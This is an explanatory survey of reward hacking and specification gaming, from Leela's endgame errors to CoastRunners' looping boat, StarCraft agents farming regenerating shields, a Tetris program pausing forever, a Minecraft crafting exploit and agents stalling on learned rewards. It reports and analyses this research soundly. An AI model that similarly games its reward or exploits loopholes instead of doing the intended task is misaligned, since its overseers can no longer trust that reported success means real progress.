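Researchers can use the exact tables for small chess endings to check whether a program's moves keep the best possible result. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on all the three- and four-piece endings in which a wrong move could change the result. They compared an early network with a much stronger one. They also compared the move that each network suggested by itself with the move that Leela chose after a search of 400 simulations. In the six four-piece endings, which contain about 20.6 million positions, their counts give these totals:

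| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings. But in one pawn ending, the strong network suggested the winning move, while searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a drawing move because the network overrated the resulting position. Leela settled on the winning move only after about 2,700 simulations.

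Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a move that delayed a win but kept it was treated as correct. Their figures therefore don't measure how often Leela delays a win. A program could pass this test on every move and still draw under the 50-move rule. Haque and colleagues left measuring how often that would happen to future work.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines using the same definition of a mistake. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.5% of winning positions and Leela in 1.3%. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network, but like Leela, it still depends on search to correct the network's errors.

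Current engines avoid aimless wins and most horizon errors by combining several methods. They search deeply and extend the search in unsettled positions. Once the search finds a forced mate, an engine like Stockfish no longer relies on its estimate of the position, because it can count the moves to mate and prefer shorter mates. In another game that Brausch posted, Leela took more than 180 moves to give checkmate. When he had Stockfish take over at move 31, it mated on move 52. Some programs make this switch automatically. According to Kappe, the engine Scorpio switches to a conventional search when nine pieces remain.

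### Two conditions for an ideal evaluation

Jens Christensen and Richard Korf's *A Unified Theory of Heuristic Evaluation Functions and Its Application to Learning* (1986) gives two conditions for an ideal evaluation function. The score must equal the outcome at the end of the game, and it must stay constant along the best line of play. The score of any position must therefore equal the result the game will have if both players play their best from there. Shannon considered this exact evaluation out of reach.

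Samuel's learning rule was designed to keep the score steady during good play, but it didn't ensure that wins scored higher than losses. A formula that gives every position the same score keeps the score steady but can't distinguish a win from a loss. The piece-advantage term meets neither condition. A player with more pieces can still lose if they are all blocked, and good play sometimes requires giving up a piece, which lowers the score.

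The main problem in Berliner's position is that the material count fails the second condition. Even if both sides play their best, the count stays level until Black takes the bishop, and then it drops. An evaluation that met the condition would already count the bishop on a4 as lost. Delaying the capture could not raise the score, so the program would gain nothing by giving up the pawn and then the rook.

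Leela's estimate comes much closer to meeting both conditions, but even an exact estimate would not have prevented the dawdling. If a win counts as 1, the ideal score is 1 after every move that keeps the win, whether mate is 5 moves away or 50. A program that followed this score could wander until the 50-move rule was about to turn the win into a draw, because only then would moves that make progress score higher than the others. Samuel's adjustment and the moves-left output solve this by deliberately breaking the second condition, so that the score rises slightly as the win gets closer.

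## Which agents have chased points and bonuses instead of winning?

The horizon effect usually misleads a chess program for a few moves at a time, but an agent that learns from rewards can pursue the wrong thing for entire games, because training reinforces whatever brought reward. These mistakes are easiest to judge when people wrote the measure by hand, since we can compare what they rewarded with what they wanted.

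### The bicycle and the soccer player

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling over will rarely reach a distant goal, so in their first experiments they also rewarded it for driving toward the goal. They did not punish it for driving away, so the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

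On a circle with a radius of 30 meters, the bicycle gets about 60 meters closer to a distant goal during one half of the lap and about 60 meters farther away during the other. The agent earned reward for getting closer and lost none for moving away, so each lap earned about as much as 60 meters of real progress. Some later retellings have the bicycle circling the goal, but a circle centered on the goal would have earned nothing because the distance to the goal would never change.

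Penalizing the agent equally for moving away from the goal would have fixed the reward. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this general kind don't change which policy is best. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their agent to ride to the goal.

The paper with that proof also repeats a story from David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training a simulated soccer player. Possession matters in soccer, so they rewarded the player for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Giving the player a bonus for reaching the ball and taking it back when the player left would have removed the incentive to vibrate. The story is second-hand and only a few sentences long, with no figures, so it shows little more than that this happened at least once.

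### Targets and shields that come back

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives no points for moving along the course, only for hitting targets beside the route. OpenAI used the game in an internal test of how well its agents raced, assuming that the score would reflect finishing.

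The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

The 20% refers only to points, and the agent never finished the race. According to OpenAI, its score was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. More training on the same score would not have fixed the problem, because an agent that learned to race well would have scored lower.

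Krakovna and colleagues treat the target points as a badly designed shaping reward, but the points were the game's own score, not something OpenAI added to speed up learning. The game's designers wrote that score for people who already knew they were in a race. The course layout also mattered. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. A designer who read only the scoring rule could easily have missed the problem.

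OpenAI suggested three research directions for fixing the problem but reported no tests of them on CoastRunners. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's games, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that finishing is usually the goal. OpenAI warned that this last approach could go wrong, because an agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

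In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a separate agent controls each unit on one side of a StarCraft II battle, and the goal is to defeat the enemy army. The agents were rewarded for damaging enemies' shields as well as their health. Some enemies were Protoss, a race whose shields regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the challenge's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents had the chance to kill a Protoss unit, they instead let its shields recover and then shot them down again, over and over.

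Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 100 of shields, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each point of damage it deals. The agent gets 200 if it kills the unit right away, but 500 if it first drains the shields and lets them recover fully three times.

Samvelyan's account doesn't include the agents' win rate or how often they did this. The developers patched the exploit, but rewarding only the outcome would not have fully solved the problem either. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalled early experiments without any shaping reward, in which the rewards kept rising and training seemed to be going well. The researchers then watched the battles and saw that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents controlled them. Once they left, StarCraft's built-in AI took over and fought fairly well. The agents were winning, but the researchers had wanted them to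 learn how to fight. They fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary instead of changing the reward.

### Who chose to stay upstairs in NetHack?

Some high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge stayed near the top of the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues say the agents learned to do this, but the organizers' report, by Hambro and colleagues, suggests that the human teams deliberately chose much of this behavior.

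The organizers ranked entries by number of Ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the order. Each program had to play a rotating set of characters, some much weaker than others. Improving a strong character's already good score did little for a team's median, so teams had to keep their weak characters alive long enough to collect some points.

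Some teams therefore kept their programs on the top levels to avoid dangerous monsters. This probably contributed to the many deaths by starvation, since a hero who doesn't explore soon runs out of food. Some programs also ended a game early once they had enough points, to avoid running out of evaluation time. The best entry in the neural track quit 46% of its games.

Most of the leading programs could not have learned these habits from rewards. The top three entries overall were hand-written bots without neural networks. The winner of the neural track, which mostly stayed on the first level, used a trained network only for fighting, while hand-written rules decided when to fight, eat or explore. Some of the other neural entries did learn from rewards throughout, so Dharna and colleagues' description may fit them better. But the teams pursued the score at least as much as their programs did.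 They knew the goal was Ascension, and they optimized the median score because it decided the ranking.

Hambro and colleagues concluded that future competitions needed a measure that better reflected progress, perhaps one that recorded particular achievements along the way. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* later took a different approach. It still trains its agents on the score but uses BALROG's estimate as its main measure of progress. This makes it easier to notice when points aren't bringing an agent closer to winning, though it doesn't stop the agent from collecting them.

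Agents have become much better at NetHack since 2021. The winning bot of that year did best with Valkyries, among the easiest characters. It scored over 30,000 points in about one Valkyrie game in 20, and reached dungeon level 10 and experience level 10 about as often, though usually not all in the same game. In January 2026, language models still struggled with the game through an interface that Kenny had built for them. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own interface, came close to winning on its first attempt, and won in September with a dwarven Valkyrie.

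The search system that Ryan and colleagues announced in November is more reliable. When it finds a win within its five-minute limit, it typically takes less than two minutes. But it searches for a winning path through a given dungeon, while Astra had to survive a single game on a public server, so the two achievements are different in kind. Neither result shows whether an agent trained only on the score could reach Ascension.

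### Tetris on pause

Tom Murphy tried to avoid writing a separate measure of progress for each game. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* (2013) describes his program, which derived a measure from a recording of a person playing. The games ran on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console with 2,048 bytes of working memory. Without any information about what each byte meant, the program looked for bytes whose values tended to rise during the recording, on the assumption that good players make important numbers go up.

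A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., Mario's position on the screen rises as he runs to the right but drops back when he enters a new level. The program therefore also looked for ordered lists of bytes, which it compared the way we compare times on a clock. Just as 3:05 is later than 2:50, a higher level number counts as progress even if Mario's position has gone back to the start.

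To play, the program tried different sequences of button presses in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can return to any earlier moment. It then picked the sequence that most increased the numbers it had found. This was enough to finish the first level of Super Mario Bros.

The program did badly at Tetris, in which the player clears falling blocks by fitting them into complete rows. Dropping a block earns a few points immediately, but clearing a row takes planning, so the program piled up blocks with little regard for gaps. When the pile had almost reached the top and the next block would have ended the game, the program paused the game indefinitely.

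The program paused Tetris because every other available choice led to the end of the game, while none of the numbers in its measure could fall during a pause. Murphy didn't offer a fix for this. Disabling the pause button would have stopped the behavior, but the program would then have lost, because its measure gave it little reason to stack the blocks well.

Murphy presented the pause as a joke in a paper at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the program was real. It shows that a measure can fail even if nobody has chosen what to count. The numbers rose while a person was playing well, but they were a poor guide to good play once a program was choosing its moves to raise them.

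### A shortcut that stopped paying

A more capable agent would still have had reason to circle in CoastRunners, but greater skill seems to have made a shortcut unattractive to OpenAI's Minecraft agent.

Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. Finding a diamond takes a person about ten minutes and a long chain of steps. OpenAI first trained a network to imitate people in a large collection of online videos, a method it called Video Pre-Training. It then trained the network further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining items on the way to the goal.

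Dharna and colleagues describe how the agent got some of these rewards without crafting anything. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory. The player spends no materials and can't use the item, but the agent still got the reward for it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but without a real table it could not make even a wooden pickaxe, one of the easiest tools in the game. The researchers thought this was the main reason agents that started from the general imitation network failed to get any further.

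Agents that started from a different network, trained on the first few minutes of human games, did not take the shortcut. People spend those minutes gathering wood and making tables and simple tools, so these agents were already better at the intended steps.

This could matter because an action's value includes the later rewards it leads to, as well as its immediate reward. Suppose a crafting table earns a reward of 1, and the tools made with it earn another 10. A fake table also earns 1 but can't be used to make tools. If an agent can't yet make the tools, both tables are worth 1 to it, so it has a reason to choose the fake, which is easier to get. If an agent usually goes on to make the tools, a real table is worth 11 (ignoring discounting) and a fake is still worth 1, so it has no reason to exploit the same error in the reward function.

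Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that reaches the later items often enough will abandon the shortcut, even if it finds it again. This seems plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared agents with different starting points and only hypothesized about why they differed. The more skilled agents may simply have come across the shortcut less often. The argument also works only if the intended route scores more in the end, and in CoastRunners it scored less.

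### How representative are these cases?

We can't use these stories to estimate how often hand-written measures fail, because people collected them for being striking. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020 from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. Dharna and colleagues published 26 in August 2026, including 16 new firsthand accounts. Their collection covers many fields besides games and represents the work of over 100 researchers. Neither group tried to count the reward functions that worked as intended.

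Many hand-written rewards have worked. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent whose hand-written rewards Zhai and colleagues analyzed, beat the reigning world champions in 2019. As a precaution, its designers subtracted the other team's average reward from each player's own, so that the two teams could not both gain reward from some harmless activity. One team could still collect points at the other's expense, but in Dota 2 that is usually a good way to win.

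Rewards for intermediate steps also helped in robot soccer. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested the effect of removing individual rewards. Without a reward for moving forward, the agent did not learn the basic soccer skill at all. Without a reward for moving toward the ball, it learned the basic skill more slowly but ended up slightly better at it, while an agent trained without that reward for the full one-on-one game ended up slightly worse. Such comparisons are more informative than anecdotes because they show what each reward contributed, including harms too small to be reported as anecdotes.

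There is also a bias toward undercounting, since researchers often fix a faulty reward and never write about it. Dharna and colleagues note that most such stories circulate informally. Samvelyan gave them his account of the shields seven years after the StarCraft challenge appeared. Dharna and colleagues also write that most experienced developers have come to expect loopholes in most reward functions. That judgment is based on experience, not measurement, but it suggests that the published cases are a small part of the total.

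Published successes can also mislead if the tests were too easy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a shaping method whose inventors believed they had proved that it could never change the best policy. The method had sped up learning in two tasks, but both tests used good advice. The paper showed that the proof contained a mistake and that bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy.

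It can be unclear whether a case is a failure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms want to know how well an algorithm maximizes the score, so they see an unexpected way to score as a good sign. The CoastRunners agent did very well by that standard and failed only at racing, which OpenAI had meant to test.

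## Can curiosity distract an agent from the game?

A designer who writes a bonus by hand has to decide what counts as progress in that game. Novelty rewards avoid this because an agent can earn them for reaching unfamiliar states in any game. Researchers often call an agent with such a reward curious. Curiosity can lead an agent to points it would otherwise never find, but it can also keep the agent watching scenery that keeps changing.

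### How random network distillation works

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced the two-network novelty reward that Küttler and colleagues later tried in NetHack. The first network, whose random weights stay fixed, turns each game screen into a list of numbers, which mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. The second network tries to predict those numbers. At each step:

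1. The agent acts and sees a new screen.
2. Both networks process the screen.
3. The agent receives the squared difference between their outputs as its novelty reward.
4. The second network trains on the screen, which improves its predictions for similar screens.

Suppose the fixed network turns a room into the numbers 0.3 and −1.2, and the second network predicts 0.1 and −0.2. The reward is the squared error, 0.2² + 1.0² = 1.04. After many visits, the second network predicts 0.3 and −1.1, and the reward falls to 0.01. A room the agent has never visited will probably produce a large error again.

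Researchers add the novelty reward to the task reward, and it helps most when the task reward is rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer climbs through underground rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls. An agent that moves at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. An agent with a novelty reward gets some reward for each new ladder or ledge it reaches, long before it scores any points.

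Burda and colleagues first trained agents with novelty as the only reward. These agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. They also scored points, because they collected keys to open the doors to new rooms. But once picking up an item had become routine, the agents had no reason to keep doing it, so their scores did not stay high.

When Burda and colleagues combined the rewards for novelty and points, they let the agent count novelty it might find in later games, so that the risk of dying wouldn't stop it from trying a dangerous jump. They didn't let it count points from later games, because it could then have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this forever.

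### The noisy-television problem

Other novelty rewards grow with the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. If the agent can toss a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5. If the reward is the squared error, the agent receives 0.25 on every toss, no matter how often it has tossed the coin before. With a discount factor of 0.99, tossing forever is worth 25, so the agent would choose it over a reward of 20 that ended the game, even if that reward were one step away. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because a screen of static is just as unpredictable.

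Random network distillation handles the coin well because heads and tails are only two screens, and the second network can learn the right output for each. Static is harder because even a television with only 100 black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ pictures, so the network has to generalise from the ones it has seen. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) warn that the method can keep treating random observations as new.

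Burda and colleagues compared their method with a version that predicts the next screen from the current screen and action. Their Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the prediction-based reward ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it couldn't know whether its next step would take it across, so its error never went away. These are the average scores at the end of training:

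| Game | Random network distillation | Error in predicting the next screen | No novelty reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent would have done better without a curiosity reward than with the kind that got it stuck. The same reward was very useful in Venture, where an agent without it scored nothing.

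### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden's agent got stuck on ordinary scenery in Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player travels between towns and catches and trains creatures. At each step, his first reward function compared the current screen with a collection of shrunken screenshots. If none was within a set distance of the current screen, the agent received a reward and the new screen was added to the collection.

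At first this worked well, and the agent quickly learned to leave the starting room. Outside, it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked around. Each new combination of animation and character positions could count as a new screen. If three characters each wander around a separate patch of 20 squares, their positions alone can produce 8,000 different screens. The agent could find new screens much more easily by watching this scene than by travelling to the next town.

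Whidden fixed this by raising the distance at which a screen counted as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. But a higher threshold can also hide small changes that matter, such as a door opening.

Dharna and colleagues say the agent was trapped because it was rewarded for novelty and saw the flowers' random animation as raw pixels. The movement would not have trapped an agent that saw only the label "flowers", but the researchers suspect that such an agent might find another endless source of novelty among the labels.

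With the fix, the agent beat the first of the game's gym leaders but couldn't get through the cave at Mt. Moon even after 50,000 hours of training, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*. A later agent, described in *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reached Cerulean City on the other side of the cave.

### Dancing with skulls

Random network distillation led to a different distraction in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to play with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in Pitfall! as well. They suggested that such moments stay novel because they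 are hard to reach and survive, so the agent has seen relatively few of them.

This comes from watching the agent play, without counting how often it happened or testing the explanation. It also differs from the two-room case, because the agent usually first took the points it knew about. If an agent expects no more points whatever it does, even a tiny novelty reward is enough to decide its next move.

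The agent did have more to gain, since it rarely finished the first level. The level's last room lies behind two locked doors. There are four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them earns points immediately. Burda and colleagues concluded that the novelty reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points. The points distracted the agent in this case, and a larger novelty reward for saving the keys might have helped.

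Later agents have scored far more. Mhammedi and Cohan list scores of 9,429 for MEME and about 14,500 for BYOL-Hindsight, two newer agents that use novelty rewards. They list 43,791 for Go-Explore, which returns to promising states and explores from there. Mhammedi and Cohan's method averaged 196,312. It searches by resetting the game to saved states, then trains an agent on the best routes, so the gain does not come from a better novelty reward alone. They also had to block a newly discovered bug in the game that the search could have exploited.

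The game remains hard for an agent that learns from a single copy of it, without resets. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained such an agent on 200 million frames, about a tenth of what Burda and colleagues used. It did better than the three agents they compared it with but didn't beat the human reference score.

### Does curiosity help in other games?

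Montezuma's Revenge is a favorable test for novelty rewards because seeing new rooms and scoring points are closely linked in it. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the benefit carries over to other games. The researchers added four novelty rewards, one at a time, to the same learning algorithm and ran each version on 60 Atari games. For comparison, they used an agent that simply takes a random action a small fraction of the time.

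All four rewards beat random actions in Montezuma's Revenge. On six other games known to be hard to explore, they made no visible difference overall, and random actions did clearly better in Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the rewards raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others. After 50 million frames, for example, a reward based on estimated visit counts had raised the score from 4,916 to 19,228 in Seaquest but cut it from 62 to 5 in Robotank.

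The researchers had tuned the rewards on Montezuma's Revenge, which might have made the agents too curious for easier games. They tuned two of the rewards again on five other games, but the overall result was the same. The study measured scores rather than what the agents were doing, so it doesn't show that novelty distracted the agents wherever their scores fell. The benefit may have been small because the learning algorithm already replayed rare, important experiences more often, making a novelty reward redundant.

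A low score also doesn't mean that a curious agent is playing aimlessly. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared agents' behavior with that of human players. They recorded about 2.1 billion steps by agents trained on points, on novelty or on both, along with agents that acted randomly or did nothing. The recordings covered three Atari games and a wood-chopping task in Minecraft. For each of 26 pairs of agent and game, they calculated three intrinsic measures and correlated them with task reward and similarity to human play:

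| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of screens seen | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gained about the game | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Influence over what happens next | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The result is plausible because people explore games as well as score in them, but part of it may come from how Matusch and colleagues defined similarity. They shrank each screen to 8 × 8 pixels and counted the distinct screens that both the agent and the human players had seen, as a share of those that either had seen. If the agent and the humans each saw 100 distinct screens and had 50 in common, the similarity was 50/150, or one third. An agent that sees more kinds of screen has more chances to match a human, regardless of what it does on them. The correlations also describe a fixed set of agents, so they don't show that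 training an agent much harder on one of these measures would make it more humanlike.

### Does the distraction wear off?

The main defence of novelty rewards, described in *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), is that they disappear as the agent becomes familiar with the game, leaving only the task reward. A distraction would then use up some training time but would not affect the final policy.

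How long curiosity distracts an agent depends on how many different states it can visit. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1/√n for its nth visit to a state, a common formula, and could earn an average of 0.05 per step by playing on. A single state stops being worth visiting after 400 visits. The 8,000 screens made by three wandering characters would together take 3.2 million steps to stop being worth visiting. If every screen is new, as with static, the reward never falls unless the agent can recognise that the screens are alike.

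The defence fails for the agent that moved between two rooms. Burda and colleagues saw this behaviour after training had settled, and more experience could not remove the uncertainty at the boundary. The defence may hold for the Pokémon agent, but Whidden changed the threshold instead of waiting to see whether it did. The skulls are an intermediate case. A skull's novelty should fade as the agent practises, but by then it had run out of points it knew how to get, so even a faded reward could guide it.

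A fading bonus may also make an agent lose interest in a place before it has found what the place leads to. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, none of the bonuses brought a general improvement on the hard games, and only random network distillation benefited from the longer training in Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that once agents stop making progress, their bonus may collapse, so that they hardly explore.

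Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore designed a reward that doesn't fade completely. Their agent remembers what it has seen in the current game, earns less for returning to it, and starts the next game with an empty memory. To keep novelty from distracting the agent forever, they trained several policies together, each giving novelty a different weight. One gives it zero weight and pursues only the task reward, but still learns from what the others find. The agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where random network distillation had scored −3.

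### Novelty rewards that resist noise

An agent can resist noise by ignoring whatever it can't control. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a network to infer from two successive screens which action the agent had taken between them. Passing traffic doesn't help with that task, so the network tends not to represent it. Lintunen and Machado use a similar filter, because otherwise their agent could earn rewards for a timer counting down. In their tests, the filter improved performance.

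Their agent has two other protections. It uses intrinsic rewards only to learn skills, such as climbing down a ladder, and a separate network chooses among skills and ordinary actions using the game's own reward. Each skill is rewarded for the change in a learned feature of the screen, so the rewards for going in a circle cancel out as long as training doesn't alter that feature along the way.

Ignoring what the agent can't control is less helpful when the agent holds the remote. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested this in a simple driving task with an extra action that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. They measured the share of the task's states that each agent visited:

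| Source of the novelty reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, with a filter for what the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The filter probably failed because the agent's own action caused the noise. The first row is their own method, which rewards the agent for getting better at predicting instead of for predicting badly. The reward is the natural logarithm of the error expected from the previous version of the model divided by the current error. If the error for opening a door falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. For the coin, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the reward is 0.

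Learning progress lost the least to noise, but without noise it explored less than four of the other methods tested. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied widely. Hou and colleagues report that their agent began to score well in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million.

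This reward would probably have solved Whidden's problem with the flowers. A repeating animation soon becomes predictable, and characters who wander at random offer little to learn. But an agent can also get better at predicting things that have nothing to do with winning, and it will receive a reward for that until it has learned them.

Mhammedi and Cohan limit the damage by keeping novelty separate from points. Their search runs many copies of the game, picks the surviving copy with the most points, and uses novelty only to break ties, so no amount of static can outweigh a single point. When points are rare, however, most copies are tied most of the time, and the search failed in Montezuma's Revenge without novelty to guide it. Static could still delay the search between points. The method also relies on more points meaning more progress, which was not true in CoastRunners.

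## What happens when people or language models judge the progress?

A novelty reward can be as high for a waving flower as for an opening door, but a person watching the screen knows that the door matters. Researchers have therefore trained agents on people's judgements of progress and, more recently, on those of language models. However, these judges tend to rate promising situations highly, and an agent that earns reward for being in one may have no reason to leave it.

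### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual method asks the judge only which of two short clips of play is better. A neural network called the reward model assigns a number to every screen, and adding up these numbers over a clip gives its total predicted reward, R. The method assumes that the judge chooses between the clips with this probability:

P(judge prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

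If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If R₁ is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if R₁ is higher by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices the judge made. The agent then learns from the predicted rewards as it would from any other rewards.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used this method on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated an expert's games and then learned from comparisons of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, without seeing the score. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work for a person making 750 an hour. The agents played Pong and the racing game Enduro better than people do. With only about 1,000 comparisons, they did better than agents trained only by imitation in seven of the nine games.

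Comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because it changes both clips' totals by the same amount. In the *DERAIL* task, that constant determined whether an agent earned more reward by finishing. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from their agents, so that play looked like one endless game.

Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. A judge who always picks the clip with more points gives the same answer for 11 points against 10 as for 100 against 10. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model did not learn how much more the player gets for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface, so its games ended early. Hiding the ends of games contributed to this, because the penalty that replaced them was smaller than the reward the agent gained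 by staying down and shooting.

### Why promising positions earn reward

Suppose two chess clips start from the same position, and White wins a queen in one and pushes a pawn in the other. Neither clip shows checkmate, so if only winning counts, both have a true reward of 0. A sensible judge will still choose the clip where White wins the queen. The formula has no term for what happens after the clip, so the reward model can fit that choice only by rewarding being a queen ahead.

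Marklund and colleagues, whose three-state example showed how small a misplaced reward can be and still do harm, also analyzed how a learned reward comes to be misplaced. They assume that the judge adds up the true rewards r in a clip and then adds the value V of the state where it ends:

worth of a clip = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The judge then chooses by the same formula as before, with these worths in place of R₁ and R₂. But the reward model is fitted as if the judge had looked only at rewards.

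Their Theorem 2 covers the simplest case. Each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states to one another, directly or through a chain, and there is no limit on the number of comparisons. The learned reward r̂ then satisfies

r̂(s) = V(s) + k

for every state s, where k is a constant. In other words, the agent receives the value of each state as if it were the reward for being there.

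The proof relies on both clips starting in the same state. That state cancels out of the judge's comparison, so the judge's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states reached. It also cancels out of the reward model's prediction, which depends only on the difference in learned reward between the same two states. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model predicts the judge's real choice probabilities, so the two differences must be equal. Chains of comparisons extend this equality to every pair of states.

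In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the values of the instrumental and terminal goals were 18.6 and 19.8. Because the gap is only about 1.2, a judge who compares staying at the instrumental goal with moving on chooses moving on about 77% of the time. The learned rewards of the two states therefore differ by 1.2, while their true rewards differ by 21. If k is 0, an agent trained on the learned reward gets 18.6 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and an average of about 0.4 by always moving, so it stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step.

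Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example for every ε between 0 and 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). The bound is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100 and 2.3 when ε is 1/2, so almost any worthwhile terminal goal meets this condition.

The judge in this example knows the exact value of every state and usually picks the better step. More comparisons wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes an unlimited number. The mistake comes from treating a judgement about prospects as one about reward. Theorem 2 also holds for whatever values the judge has in mind, so if the judge is wrong about what leads to winning, the learned reward will contain the same error.

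Real clips are longer than one step, and for such clips Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to be a mixture of reward and value. Their Theorem 1 shows that even a small share of value can do harm.

Judges may also rate moves instead of positions. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and others on rewards that measure how far each action falls short of the best one available. The best action earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent loses reward by waiting in a promising position when moving on would be better. These rewards don't change which policy is best, but in Knox's experiments, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this measure.

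### The ladder and the window

To test their learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning during play. The predicted reward went up during training while the game score collapsed.

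Marklund and colleagues describe two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, a detective game, the agent has to jump up to catch a suspect hiding behind a window. It walked left and right beneath the window instead, collecting predicted reward but no points.

Marklund and colleagues attribute the ladder case to confusing reward with value. The top rung is valuable because it leads to the key, and the agent can stand on it indefinitely. They think there was also another cause in Private Eye, where the agent sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the reward model rewarded almost catching the suspect.

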